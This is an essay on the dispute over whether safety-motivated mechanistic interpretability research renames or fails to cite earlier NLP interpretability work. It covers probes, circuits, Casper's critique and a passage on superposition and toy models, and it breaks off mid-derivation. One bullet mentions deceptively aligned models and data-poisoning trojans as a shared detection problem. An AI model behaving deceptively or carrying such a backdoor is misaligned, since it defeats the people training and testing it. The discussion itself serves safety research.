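# Accusations of rediscovery and uncited prior work in safety-motivated interpretability

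## Two communities that study the insides of language models

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, it works without anyone knowing how. Two groups of researchers have tried to explain how language models, the networks behind chatbots and machine translation, work. One belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that builds and studies software for human language, and publishes mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The other grew up around a series of online articles about image-recognition networks and around forums where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Many of its members call their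 work mechanistic interpretability. "Safety-motivated interpretability" is a fair label for the whole group, since worry about those dangers drew many of them in.

From 2023 on, NLP academics and some people within the safety community accused safety-motivated interpretability researchers, the newer group, of repeating, renaming or ignoring published research. The accusation has more merit in some cases than in others.

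### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then computes new vectors from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

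Most current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. The neurons are in the feedforward part. Each neuron multiplies every entry of the incoming vector *x* by the matching entry in its own list of weights *w*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function *g*, so its activation is *g*(*x*·*w*). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for values that come out of such a function. Other authors use it for any single entry of an activation vector.

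*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer. For example, if three neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 1, and a direction gives them weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the input scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along that direction. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the others.

Researchers turned to directions because single neurons are often poor units of study. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic. A network may still represent a concept as a direction when no single neuron is dedicated to it, and researchers usually call a property represented this way a feature.

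Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. In older NLP systems, a feature was an input that an engineer chose by hand, such as a word's grammatical class. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe much of the research on neural language models as a search for the same linguistic concepts inside networks that had not been given them. For Olah and colleagues, a feature is any scalar function of the input, typically a direction. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from the safety side, also require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Two readers can therefore agree on everything an old paper reports and still disagree about whether it "found features".

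An attention head is the component that moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. For the current position *i*, the head computes a weight *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> for every position *j* up to and including *i*; the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the vector *x*<sub>*j*</sub> at each of those positions by a learned matrix *W*, and its output is the weighted sum:

output<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j* ≤ *i*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> *W*

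Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that the weights *a*, which determine where information comes from, are separable from the matrix *W*, which determines what information moves. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head at the word "cabinet" might put most of its weight on "keys" and carry over the fact that the subject is plural, which the model needs to predict "are" rather than "is".

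The most common way to test whether a model's activations carry a piece of information, such as whether a subject is plural, is to train a probe. The researcher freezes a trained model, runs it on text that people have labelled with the property, and records the activations. She then trains a simple classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information in some form. Belinkov and Glass describe a 2016 study in which Shi and colleagues probed two translation models, English to French and English to German. The probes recovered a good deal of syntax. Lower layers preserved local properties of words, and the upper layer held more of the global structure of the sentence.

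A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov and Glass give an example from translation. A classifier could read the tense of a sentence from the model's internal vector about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time, so the model failed to use some of the information it had encoded.

### The academic line

Researchers have studied the insides of neural networks for language since long before deep learning. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned the English past tense, and studied a version with only 8 input and 8 output units because it was small enough to describe exhaustively. Around 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words, to predict the next word in artificial sentences. He grouped words by the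 activations they produced. He also projected the activations onto dimensions that tracked properties such as whether a sentence was singular or plural, which is close to what researchers now call finding a direction.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the fullest history of the two communities, dates the modern field to about 2016. Early work focused on LSTMs, recurrent networks designed to retain information for longer than earlier ones could. In 2016, for instance, Tal Linzen and colleagues tested whether LSTMs could make verbs agree with their subjects. They found that models trained only to predict words handled the common cases but needed explicit training on agreement for the harder ones.

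In October 2018 this work got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, reported 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). The best-paper award went to Giulianelli and colleagues, who used probes to follow subject–verb agreement through a language model. They then shifted the model's activations in the direction that would correct the probes' mistakes, and the model's own predictions improved. Two other submissions analysed attention heads in transformers, an architecture then about a year old.

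The main conference recognised the field in 2020 with a track on interpretability and analysis. The organisers announced it in ACL 2020's *The first call for papers is out*, under the heading "Let's face it. It's a track now." They said in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) that they added it because the race for performance had made it critical to understand how the best models behave. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience before then. The field was therefore only just established when the other community arrived.

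### The safety line

The other community's founding text, *Zoom In*, came out the same spring and was about an image classifier rather than a language model. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published it in the online journal Distill on 10 March 2020. It was the first article in the Circuits thread, a series that aimed to explain the classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. They used "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them.

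Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They gave seven lines of evidence, which included generating images that most excite the neurons and rotating photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next started. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and found that it largely mimicked the original. They made three general claims: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues wrote that these claims "aren't totally novel" and pointed to precedents for the first and third.

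Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and began studying language models. On 22 December 2021 Elhage and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the first paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread series. The paper's opening paragraphs justify the work on safety grounds, arguing that if people could reverse engineer a language model as a programmer reverse engineers a compiled program, they might explain its harmful behaviours and perhaps anticipate those of later models. Like Rumelhart and McClelland, the team began with networks small enough to take apart, in this case transformers of at most two layers with the feedforward parts removed. They identified induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it.

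### Why they met only after 2021

Before that move, the two groups studied different things and had different competing methods. In image recognition, researchers mostly explained networks with saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency, and Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that his approach was new and important within computer vision. In NLP, alternatives to saliency were ordinary practice. Researchers there borrowed saliency methods now and then, but mostly worked with probes, attention patterns, individual neurons and the geometry of activations.

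Vision researchers had little occasion to notice this work. Machine learning researchers at the time looked to vision for core results and treated language as an application. In the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Saphra counted over three times as many papers that referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. Then GPT-3 and its successors drew people from across the field to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe judged that the goals and methods these newcomers brought, once applied to language, were "a direct continuation of the existing field". Saphra and Wiegreffe published this judgement at BlackboxNLP, so it comes from one of the two communities, but the overlap in methods is hard to dispute.

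After mentioning the Circuits thread on vision, Elhage and colleagues write that "so far there hasn't been a comparable project for transformers or language models". This is defensible if read narrowly, since their section on related work credits several earlier studies of attention heads and distinguishes their goal, a complete account of the computation, from the earlier descriptions of patterns. Someone who had spent five years looking inside language models could still read the sentence as saying that the field did not exist. Much of the newer work appeared on blogs and forums until mid-2023, so the move to language did not bring the two groups into the same venues. *Transformer Circuits*, an enthusiastic reader's post announcing the Anthropic paper on one such forum, described it as the Circuits approach, which came from vision research, applied to language models.

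### Four charges under one word

Critics in the social media posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected use the terms "not new", "reinvent" and "rediscover", and complain of a failure to "engage" with earlier literature. They may be making different accusations: that a work leaves out a relevant citation, that its finding is old, that its method is old, or that it gives a new name to a concept that already had one.

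An invented case shows how they come apart. In 2017 Ana trains a probe on a translation model and finds that the middle layers carry the information whether a sentence is a question. She calls the direction that her probe picks out the "question axis". In 2023 Ben studies a chatbot, and any of the following might happen:

- Ben invents a technique for switching off attention heads and discovers which heads make the chatbot answer a question with another question. He never mentions Ana. The citation is missing, and everything else is new.
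- Ben cites Ana, applies his own technique, and concludes that the chatbot's middle layers carry the information whether a sentence is a question. Only the finding is old.
- Ben cites Ana, trains a probe exactly as she did, and locates sarcasm, which nobody had looked for. Only the method is old.
- Ben cites Ana, applies his own technique, and shows for the first time what a chatbot does with the question axis when a user changes language. He calls it the "inquiry feature". Only the name is at fault.

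Some of the charges are also more serious than others. Confirming Ana's finding on a very different kind of model is useful, provided that Ben presents it as confirmation. Failing to cite her is a fault however original the rest of his work is, because his readers are not directed to her results or to any criticism of them. Giving an existing idea a new name does similar damage more slowly, because a search for the new term will not find the older papers. Researchers outside safety do this too. Alishahi and colleagues list four names for the probe within NLP alone: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding.

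In the strict sense, "rediscovery" also means that the later authors reached an old result without drawing on it, which none of the four charges claims. This is a claim about what the authors knew, and a reference list can show only that they didn't cite a paper, not whether they had never heard of it, had read it and forgotten it, or had thought it irrelevant.

Four questions keep all this apart in any actual case:

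1. What had others published before, and about what kind of model? A result about LSTMs makes the same result about transformers less surprising without establishing it.
2. What did the later work do? The answer has to come from its experiments, because titles and announcements tend to claim more.
3. Whom did it cite, and for what? Elhage and colleagues say of their conceptual points that many are "implicitly or explicitly present in other papers". That disclaims priority without telling a reader whose papers to look up.
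4. What remained new once the older work is on the table? Something usually does. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who think that the newer community often reinvents NLP's methods, still credit the work on induction heads with going beyond earlier studies of single attention heads, because it explained how two heads work together.

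## Who accused whom, and what they replied

The most detailed accusation came from inside the safety community. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT who writes on the community's forums as scasper, posted "Blind Spots In AI Safety Interpretability Research". It was the fifth of twelve posts in which he judged interpretability as an engineer would, by whether it helps people find and fix faults in AI systems. That spring he told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding instead, and that people had been justifying that work in much the same way since about 2017. He worried mainly that researchers who read little outside their own circle would repeat finished work and miss tools they could have used, and less about who got credit.

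To show how small that circle was, he counted subsections in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of interpretability research he had recently written with three co-authors. One of the 21 subsections was about circuits, and the safety community's work made up a significant part of only four. These counts give a rough idea of the field's breadth, since the four surveyors chose how to divide it into subsections. They don't show whether safety researchers had read the work in the other 17.

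### Casper's five cases

Casper then argued that the community had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research. He gave five cases.

- Anyone who wants to explain a network mechanistically has to guess what program it is running and then test the guess. Casper argued that computer scientists had long studied the guessing under other names. Deriving a program from examples of input and output is program synthesis or program induction, and deriving one from the network's structure resembles translation between programming languages. There are textbooks on how hard these problems are. Circuits researchers had avoided the difficulty, he thought, by studying processes so simple that a person could write the program by hand.
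- Causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests an explanation by replacing the activations that should not matter if the explanation is right, and checking whether the model still behaves the same. Casper admired it as a test. But some people were also searching for parts of a network that they could scrub away, and he considered that search a form of network compression, which is an old technique.
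- Safety researchers write about polysemantic neurons, and about superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Casper held that deep learning researchers had been studying the same thing since 2012 as "entanglement".
- A deceptively aligned model behaves well while people train and test it, and badly later. A trojan is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which an attacker typically plants by tampering with the training data. Casper called detecting and fixing the two almost the same technical problem.
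- Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe on pairs of true and false statements without labelling which was which, and called the method contrast-consistent search. Casper would have called it contrastive probing. He also complained that their paper did not engage with the probing literature, where others had already trained probes without supervision.

The entanglement accusation is mainly that an existing idea was given a new name, and also that earlier work went uncited. Olah and colleagues mention the entanglement literature in *Zoom In* but cite none of it. Casper added that they seemed to know that literature, so he wasn't accusing them of rediscovery in the strict sense, and he granted that a 2022 paper on superposition discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. He also objected that a method used by Elhage and colleagues was not new. They had designed the softmax linear unit,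 an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete with one another. Casper pointed out that AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had already used a form of such competition, and that the new paper discussed little work of this kind.

The complaint about Burns and colleagues is also about a name and missing citations, though Casper called his own objections to the name nitpicks. The compression case is about an old method.

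Casper's comments on program synthesis and trojans don't fit any of the four charges well. In both cases he argued that two groups face the same problem, which can be true even if the later group repeated none of the earlier group's work. He also wrote that many safety researchers already understood the link with trojans and were doing excellent work on them.

### The argument underneath the post

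Many readers agreed with Casper. One saw the same habit in safety research on inferring human values from behaviour. Another thought the community had read almost nothing on causality newer than a 2008 textbook by Judea Pearl, who founded much of the modern theory. Those who disagreed made three arguments, and Casper answered most of them.

One reader objected that "reinventing" was too strong a word, accepting that circuits researchers might do well to study program synthesis but not that they had reinvented it. Another asked why Casper had left out the circuits researchers' own comparison with reverse engineering, which Olah and Nanda had both written about. Casper replied that the circuits researchers had drawn an analogy without supplying methods, whereas people outside the community had built automatic ones, such as extracting decision trees from networks. That is a reason to read the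 other literature, but it weakens the charge of reinvention, because nobody can have reinvented methods they never used. A later commenter added that by Casper's reasoning almost any scientific model is a synthesised program, including the equations for the movement of the stars.

A similar exchange concerned finite factored sets, a framework by the safety researcher Scott Garrabrant for reasoning about causes without fixing the variables in advance. One reader thought a critic was claiming that academic work already covered the framework, and asked for the page. The critic replied that he had meant only that academics and safety researchers were asking the same question. He still thought it unlikely that people who ignore hundreds of researchers working on their question would find something new. That expectation is reasonable, but it can't settle any particular case. A third reader answered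 that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and built on it explicitly.

A reader who strongly downvoted the post argued next that reframing and reinventing are good for research. Nobody sees all the consequences of what they have read, the reader said, so a new formulation can make an old idea usable. Working something out for yourself also teaches you how to get such results, which reading the answer does not. Casper, replying as scasper, accepted that some reframing is productive but saw no reason to think it reliably good. He wrote that the work on superposition had "created generational confusion and insularity that are harmful". Part of his evidence was that having two vocabularies had confused and limited him. He also argued that the entanglement researchers had produced useful methods for building networks that are easier to interpret, and that the safety community had not.

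I think both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. The benefits of reframing come from thinking the problem through afresh, and a researcher can do that and then look up who got there first. So this defence justifies the new names and the repeated work, but not the missing citations.

Another reader thought the complaint was too easy to make, because someone in academia always objects that you cited the wrong people, and almost any paper looks less original in hindsight. This reader argued that it is normal for two groups to work on one topic under different names, and that this becomes a fault only when a group is so isolated that it causes confusion or waste. The reader thought Casper's evidence fitted either situation, and that a convincing accusation would set work presented as new beside the older paper that contained it. Casper replied that the main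 problem with *Zoom In* and an earlier article by Olah's group was that they had started a line of research that was causing confusion and redundant work, not that they lacked citations.

The reader's standard is right, but Casper's post only partly meets it. The post comes closest on the softmax linear unit, where he names both a new method and an old one, but he shows only that both make neurons compete. Showing that one repeats the other would require comparing their formulas and their effects on a network.

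### An accused author answers

The clearest reply from an accused author concerned a case that Casper had not raised. The first commenter suggested that causal scrubbing might duplicate work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, but admitted to not having looked closely. Since 2020, Geiger, Icard and Potts had been developing a way to test whether a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a neural network, by intervening on the parts of each and comparing the effects.

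One of the people behind causal scrubbing replied that they had known this work well before they wrote their post, and thought their method was importantly different. They said they had forgotten to cite the work and hoped to add the citation in a forthcoming paper. If their account is accurate, causal scrubbing was not a rediscovery in the strict sense.

In another thread, a defender of causal scrubbing had listed four differences between it and the method from Geiger's group. A reader pointed out that only one of them still held for a paper the group had released in January 2023. The defender largely agreed, but later decided that the methods differed more than that in the kinds of intervention they make. The January paper came out after causal scrubbing, so only the papers from 2020 to 2022 can count as earlier work that Chan and colleagues should have cited.

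### Complaints from NLP researchers

Academics' complaints are much shorter. Most are single social media posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprinted in their reference list with the writers' permission.

| Critic | Whom or what the post is about | Complaint | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov, 2023 | A paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models through their representations | Important work that fails to engage with about five years of research on the same topics | Missing citation |
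| Shauli Ravfogel, 2023 | An unnamed post that involves an autoencoder | Apart from the autoencoder, many of the claims are already in print, and the post leaves out much of that work | Old finding, missing citation |
| Jacob Andreas, 2023 | Unnamed | It is the time of year when "we reinvent probing again" | Old method |
| Yoav Artzi, 2023 | Unnamed | An ability of language models is probably not new, and recalls an example in a 2014 paper | Old finding |
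| Michael Saxon, 2023 | Many of the "people studying LLMs" | They don't engage with the literature from ACL conferences | Missing citation |
| @typedfemale, 2023 | Anthropic | Its interpretability research should build on compressed sensing and frames, two existing areas of mathematics | Missing citation |
| Tim Davidson, 2024 | The mechanistic interpretability community | It is rediscovering that networks arrange information on curved surfaces such as loops | Old finding |

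Nearly every item on the list is a missing citation or a finding that was already known. The list doesn't include new names for existing ideas, which bothered Casper most. Andreas touched on renaming in a separate 2024 post, where he wondered whether he mainly learned from the word "mechanistic" whom the authors knew.

Several critics softened their accusations. Belinkov called the paper important. Artzi acknowledged that current models are probably much better at the task in question than older ones were. Ravfogel excluded the autoencoder from his criticism, but suspected that many of the findings didn't need it. Davidson found the situation both exciting and worrying, and recommended another researcher's work to anyone who wanted to skip some steps.

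The posts are weak evidence. Only Belinkov identifies a particular paper and its authors. In the words that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Andreas, Artzi and Saxon do not mention the safety community, and Andreas's "we" could include his own field. The targets may have been obvious at the time, since people often write such posts in reply to something their readers can see, but a reader today has to trust Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of whom the posts were about. No critic is quoted naming both a later work and the earlier one that anticipated it, though Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Belinkov's complaint covered direct precedents and better baselines.

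Some of the critics also had a personal stake in the dispute. Belinkov had co-written the 2018 survey of methods for analysing neural language models, so the neglected literature was partly his own. He had reason to be annoyed, but he was also one of the people best placed to notice the neglect.

It is not even clear who belongs to the accused community. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by its lead authors' networks and background. In their cultural sense of the term, a paper is mechanistic interpretability if its authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or through AI alignment. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his work with Zou falls on the safety side, but he has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". A complaint about his paper is therefore weak evidence of the habits of researchers who work on circuits.

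### The general claim

Saphra and Wiegreffe turned these scattered complaints into a general claim. They wrote that current research is often "reinventing" the methods and "rediscovering" the findings of early NLP interpretability researchers. To support this, they compared newer work with older work that had similar aims or techniques in four areas: the geometry of word vectors, attention patterns, individual neurons, and probes.

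Saphra and Wiegreffe also complain that the newer community is repeating old arguments, which none of the four charges covers. For example, some early probing researchers reported what a probe could find without checking what it would find in a network that had learned nothing. When others ran the comparison in 2018 and 2019, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, so in those cases a high score was not evidence that the network had learned the property. NLP researchers responded with better baselines, simpler probes and experiments that changed the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed too. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer linear probes and sparse autoencoders have many of the same weaknesses, and that recent calls to check sparse autoencoders by intervention resemble what Giulianelli and colleagues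 did with probes in 2018.

Overlooking prior work is a more serious problem than hurt feelings about credit. A researcher may duplicate an old result or, worse, miss the old criticism of a method and publish a conclusion that others have already shown the method can't support.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also caught one clear misattribution. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited activation patching to a paper by Meng and colleagues from the same year. The technique replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run to measure its effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe found it in two papers from 2020, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues. Nanda's mistake doesn't fit the idea that the community credits only itself, because he credited academics. One of them, Belinkov, co-wrote both Meng's paper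 and Vig's.

The weak point of the thesis is the word "often". Pairing old papers with new ones shows that precedents exist, but not how common the problem is, because Saphra and Wiegreffe did not sample papers from the newer community and check how many cited the relevant earlier work. Neither did Casper or the critics on social media. Saphra and Wiegreffe also grant that the newer work does better in places. For instance, its results on attention patterns more often come with causal tests.

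### Olah, Nanda and a later retelling

Olah and Nanda discussed the criticism with the people who made it. Casper thanked them for discussions and comments on his post, and Saphra and Wiegreffe thanked them for feedback on their paper. These acknowledgements don't show whether Olah or Nanda agreed with the criticism.

Nanda conceded a related point in 2023, when the BlackboxNLP workshop invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel discussion. The newer community had by then begun submitting papers to general machine learning conferences, but Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda admitted it had not made the same effort with specialised NLP tracks and workshops with similar aims. In the slides for their own talk at the workshop a year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the community rarely attended, "despite outreach". Nanda's concession was about where people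 publish, and researchers can cite a literature without attending its conferences.

In 2024, Olah publicly explained why he chose the name "mechanistic interpretability". He recalled a walk with a senior colleague at Google Brain who had lost patience with saliency maps and dismissed all interpretability as "bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look, and he thinks people have since come to use it for other things as well. On this account, he was not trying to relabel NLP researchers' work.

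In 2025 a journalist retold the dispute for a wider audience in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about how safety researchers built their own institutions outside academia. It appeared in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is also a large funder of AI safety research. According to the article, NLP researchers are frustrated with an influx of trainees in mechanistic interpretability, who "don't meaningfully engage" with academic venues and therefore tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

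The journalist's passage quotes three people, though it reads like a single complaint. Saxon was writing about people who study language models and the papers they don't read. In the same post, he also blamed rules that made it harder for young NLP researchers to publicise their work. Andreas was joking about probes, and Davidson was talking about a finding rather than a method. None of the three mentioned trainees, and the journalist added the "therefore".

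## Superposition and distributed representations

Casper's claim about superposition is easier to check than most of his others, because the older and newer researchers worked on the same simple problem of how a network can represent more things than it has units.

### Units that do more than one job

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart wrote a chapter on distributed representations for a two-volume book that persuaded many psychologists to take neural networks seriously. In a distributed representation, many units represent each thing and each unit helps to represent many things, whereas in a local representation each unit stands for one thing.

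One of their schemes, coarse coding, can locate a point on a plane. Each unit switches on when the point falls inside that unit's circular zone. Small zones that don't overlap locate the point only to within the size of a zone. Large overlapping zones locate it more precisely, because the point must lie inside every active zone and outside every inactive one, which leaves only a small area. When several points lie close together, many different arrangements of them would switch on the same units, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that coarse coding is accurate only if the things present at one time are well spread out.

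Paul Smolensky took up a related problem in 1990, which was how a network keeps track of which property belongs to which object. If the units for "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" are all active, the scene may contain a red triangle and a blue square, or a red square and a blue triangle. Smolensky gave each property a vector. To bind a colour to a shape, he multiplied every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which yields a grid of numbers called a tensor product (written ⊗). He then added the grids together:

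scene = red ⊗ triangle + blue ⊗ square

To find out what colour the triangle is, multiply the scene by the triangle's vector. With vectors of length 1, the answer is

red + (triangle · square) × blue

If the two shape vectors are at right angles, their dot product is 0 and the answer is exactly red. But four shape vectors can't all be at right angles in three dimensions. If they are spread as evenly as possible, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every pair has a dot product of −1/3, and the answer is red minus a third of blue. Smolensky analysed this kind of contamination and how it grows as a network stores more.

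In a 1991 survey, the philosopher Tim van Gelder described the different things that connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks, meant by "distributed". Some meant only that each item takes up many units. Others meant coarse coding, or breaking each item into small features. Van Gelder argued that the important idea was superposition, in which a system represents several items with the same resources, so that none of those resources belongs to one item alone. A network that stores many associations in a single set of weights does this. Connectionists therefore used the word "superposition" with something close to its current meaning three decades before safety researchers took it up.

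### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe set out the options with a simple example, which Olah (2023) borrowed in *Distributed Representations*. In it, neurons that are either on or off must represent sixteen pictures, four shapes in each of four colours.

- With sixteen neurons, each picture can have its own. A red triangle switches on one neuron. Thorpe called this a local code.
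- With eight neurons, four can stand for the colours and four for the shapes. A red triangle switches on two. This was his semi-local code.
- With four neurons, each picture can have its own pattern of on and off, just as four binary digits can write sixteen different numbers.

Thorpe also described a mixed code, in which small groups of neurons stand for a colour or a shape. Neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square.

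Using fewer neurons creates ambiguity when two pictures appear at once. Sixteen neurons can show a red triangle and a blue square without ambiguity. Eight neurons run into Smolensky's problem, because red, blue, triangle and square are all on and the pattern doesn't show which color goes with which shape. Four neurons are worse, because two pictures together can produce the code for a third. If the red triangle is 0011 and the blue square is 0101, the two together switch on 0111, which is the code for a different picture.

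There is also a cost for whatever has to read the code. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some threshold *t*. Olah considers a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. The local code makes this easy, since the neuron needs large weights only on the two pictures it should respond to. In the eight-neuron code it is impossible. Writing "black" for the weight on the black neuron, and so on, the neuron would need

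black + circle > *t* and white + triangle > *t*

black + triangle ≤ *t* and white + circle ≤ *t*

Together, the first two conditions require the four weights to sum to more than 2*t*, but the last two require the same weights to sum to no more than 2*t*. In the four-neuron code, a single later neuron can't even pick out most of the colours.

A probe trained on the local code to detect red would succeed by putting weight on the four neurons for red pictures, even though Olah would not say that the code has a feature for red.

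### Ambiguous words and tangled factors

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues brought superposition into the study of word vectors in 2016. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, give each word a single vector however many meanings it has. Arora and colleagues argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

tie ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub> tie(clothing) + *a*<sub>2</sub> tie(drawn match) + *a*<sub>3</sub> tie(fasten)

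In "Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy", Arora et al. tested whether the vector for an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. Nobody has separate vectors for the senses of a word like "tie", so they took two unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either with one made-up word, and trained the embeddings again. The made-up word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors, and the rarer word kept a substantial weight. They also used sparse coding to split word vectors into combinations of a few elements from a larger set of "atoms of discourse". The paper appeared in a journal of the ACL, so an NLP researcher could reasonably expect people working on superposition in language models to know it.

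The literature on disentanglement, which Casper thought the safety community had renamed, has a different origin. Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent wrote in a 2012 review that a good representation should "disentangle the factors of variation" in its data. In a photograph of a face, changing the lighting or turning the head changes nearly every pixel. A disentangled representation would have one dimension for the lighting and another for the pose. Early work often relied on factors the researchers knew in advance. From about 2016, others tried to find the factors without labels, mostly by training models to generate images from a short vector and encouraging each entry of that vector to control one factor.

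In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised learning of disentangled representations is impossible in general without further assumptions about the model or the data. The same data are compatible with both disentangled representations and representations that mix every factor into every dimension, and the data alone give no reason to prefer the disentangled ones.

### What the toy model showed

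Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network so small that they could watch superposition appear during training. Its inputs are artificial. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, which they call features. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze these *n* numbers into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover them:

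*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. The matrix *W* has one column *W*<sub>*i*</sub> for each feature, which is the direction that stands for that feature in the small space. The biases *b* are constants that shift each output up or down. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss

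*L* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I*<sub>*i*</sub> (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where the importance *I*<sub>*i*</sub> says how much an error on feature *i* matters.

The first experiment used five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were active all the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

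Some arithmetic shows how five features can share two dimensions. In a regular pentagon of vectors of length 1, each vector is 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two. The dot products are cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with value 1, and leave the biases at 0. Then

*W*<sup>T</sup>*Wx* = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

*x*′ = (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309)

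The network recovers feature 1 exactly, but interference also produces small positive outputs for its two neighbours, which are absent. The ReLU removes the two larger errors because they are negative. A bias of −0.309 would remove the remaining two, but would also lower feature 1 to 0.691. Making the vectors longer compensates for that, and Elhage and colleagues found that networks that learned a pentagon had both a negative bias and longer vectors.

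The result is much worse if two features are active at once. With features 1 and 3 both at 1 and no bias,

*x*′ = (0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0, 0)

Feature 2 is absent but comes out more than three times as strong as either feature that is present. Two or more of the five features are active in about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity and 26% at 80% sparsity. Like coarse coding in 1986, the pentagon works only if the features it represents rarely occur together.

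The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. The table compares three ways to put five equally important features into two dimensions. It gives the total squared error over five inputs, each with a single feature set to 1. The biases are set to 0.

| Arrangement | Error without the ReLU | Error with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one dropped | 5 | 1 |
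| Pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Dropping the three extra features is the best option without the ReLU, but far worse than either shared arrangement with it. Using earlier results by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues conclude more generally that representing more features than there are dimensions never helps in a network without activation functions.

### A sudden change, and a limit

Elhage and colleagues also asked how a feature goes from being dropped to being stored. They used two features and a single dimension to store them in, gave the first feature an importance of 1, and varied the importance *I* of the second. The three obvious arrangements are to drop the second feature, drop the first, or store both in opposite directions (*W* = [1, −1]).

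Write *p* = 1 − *S* for the probability that a feature is active. With no biases, the expected losses are

drop the second: *pI*/3

drop the first: *p*/3

store both: *p*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *I*)/6

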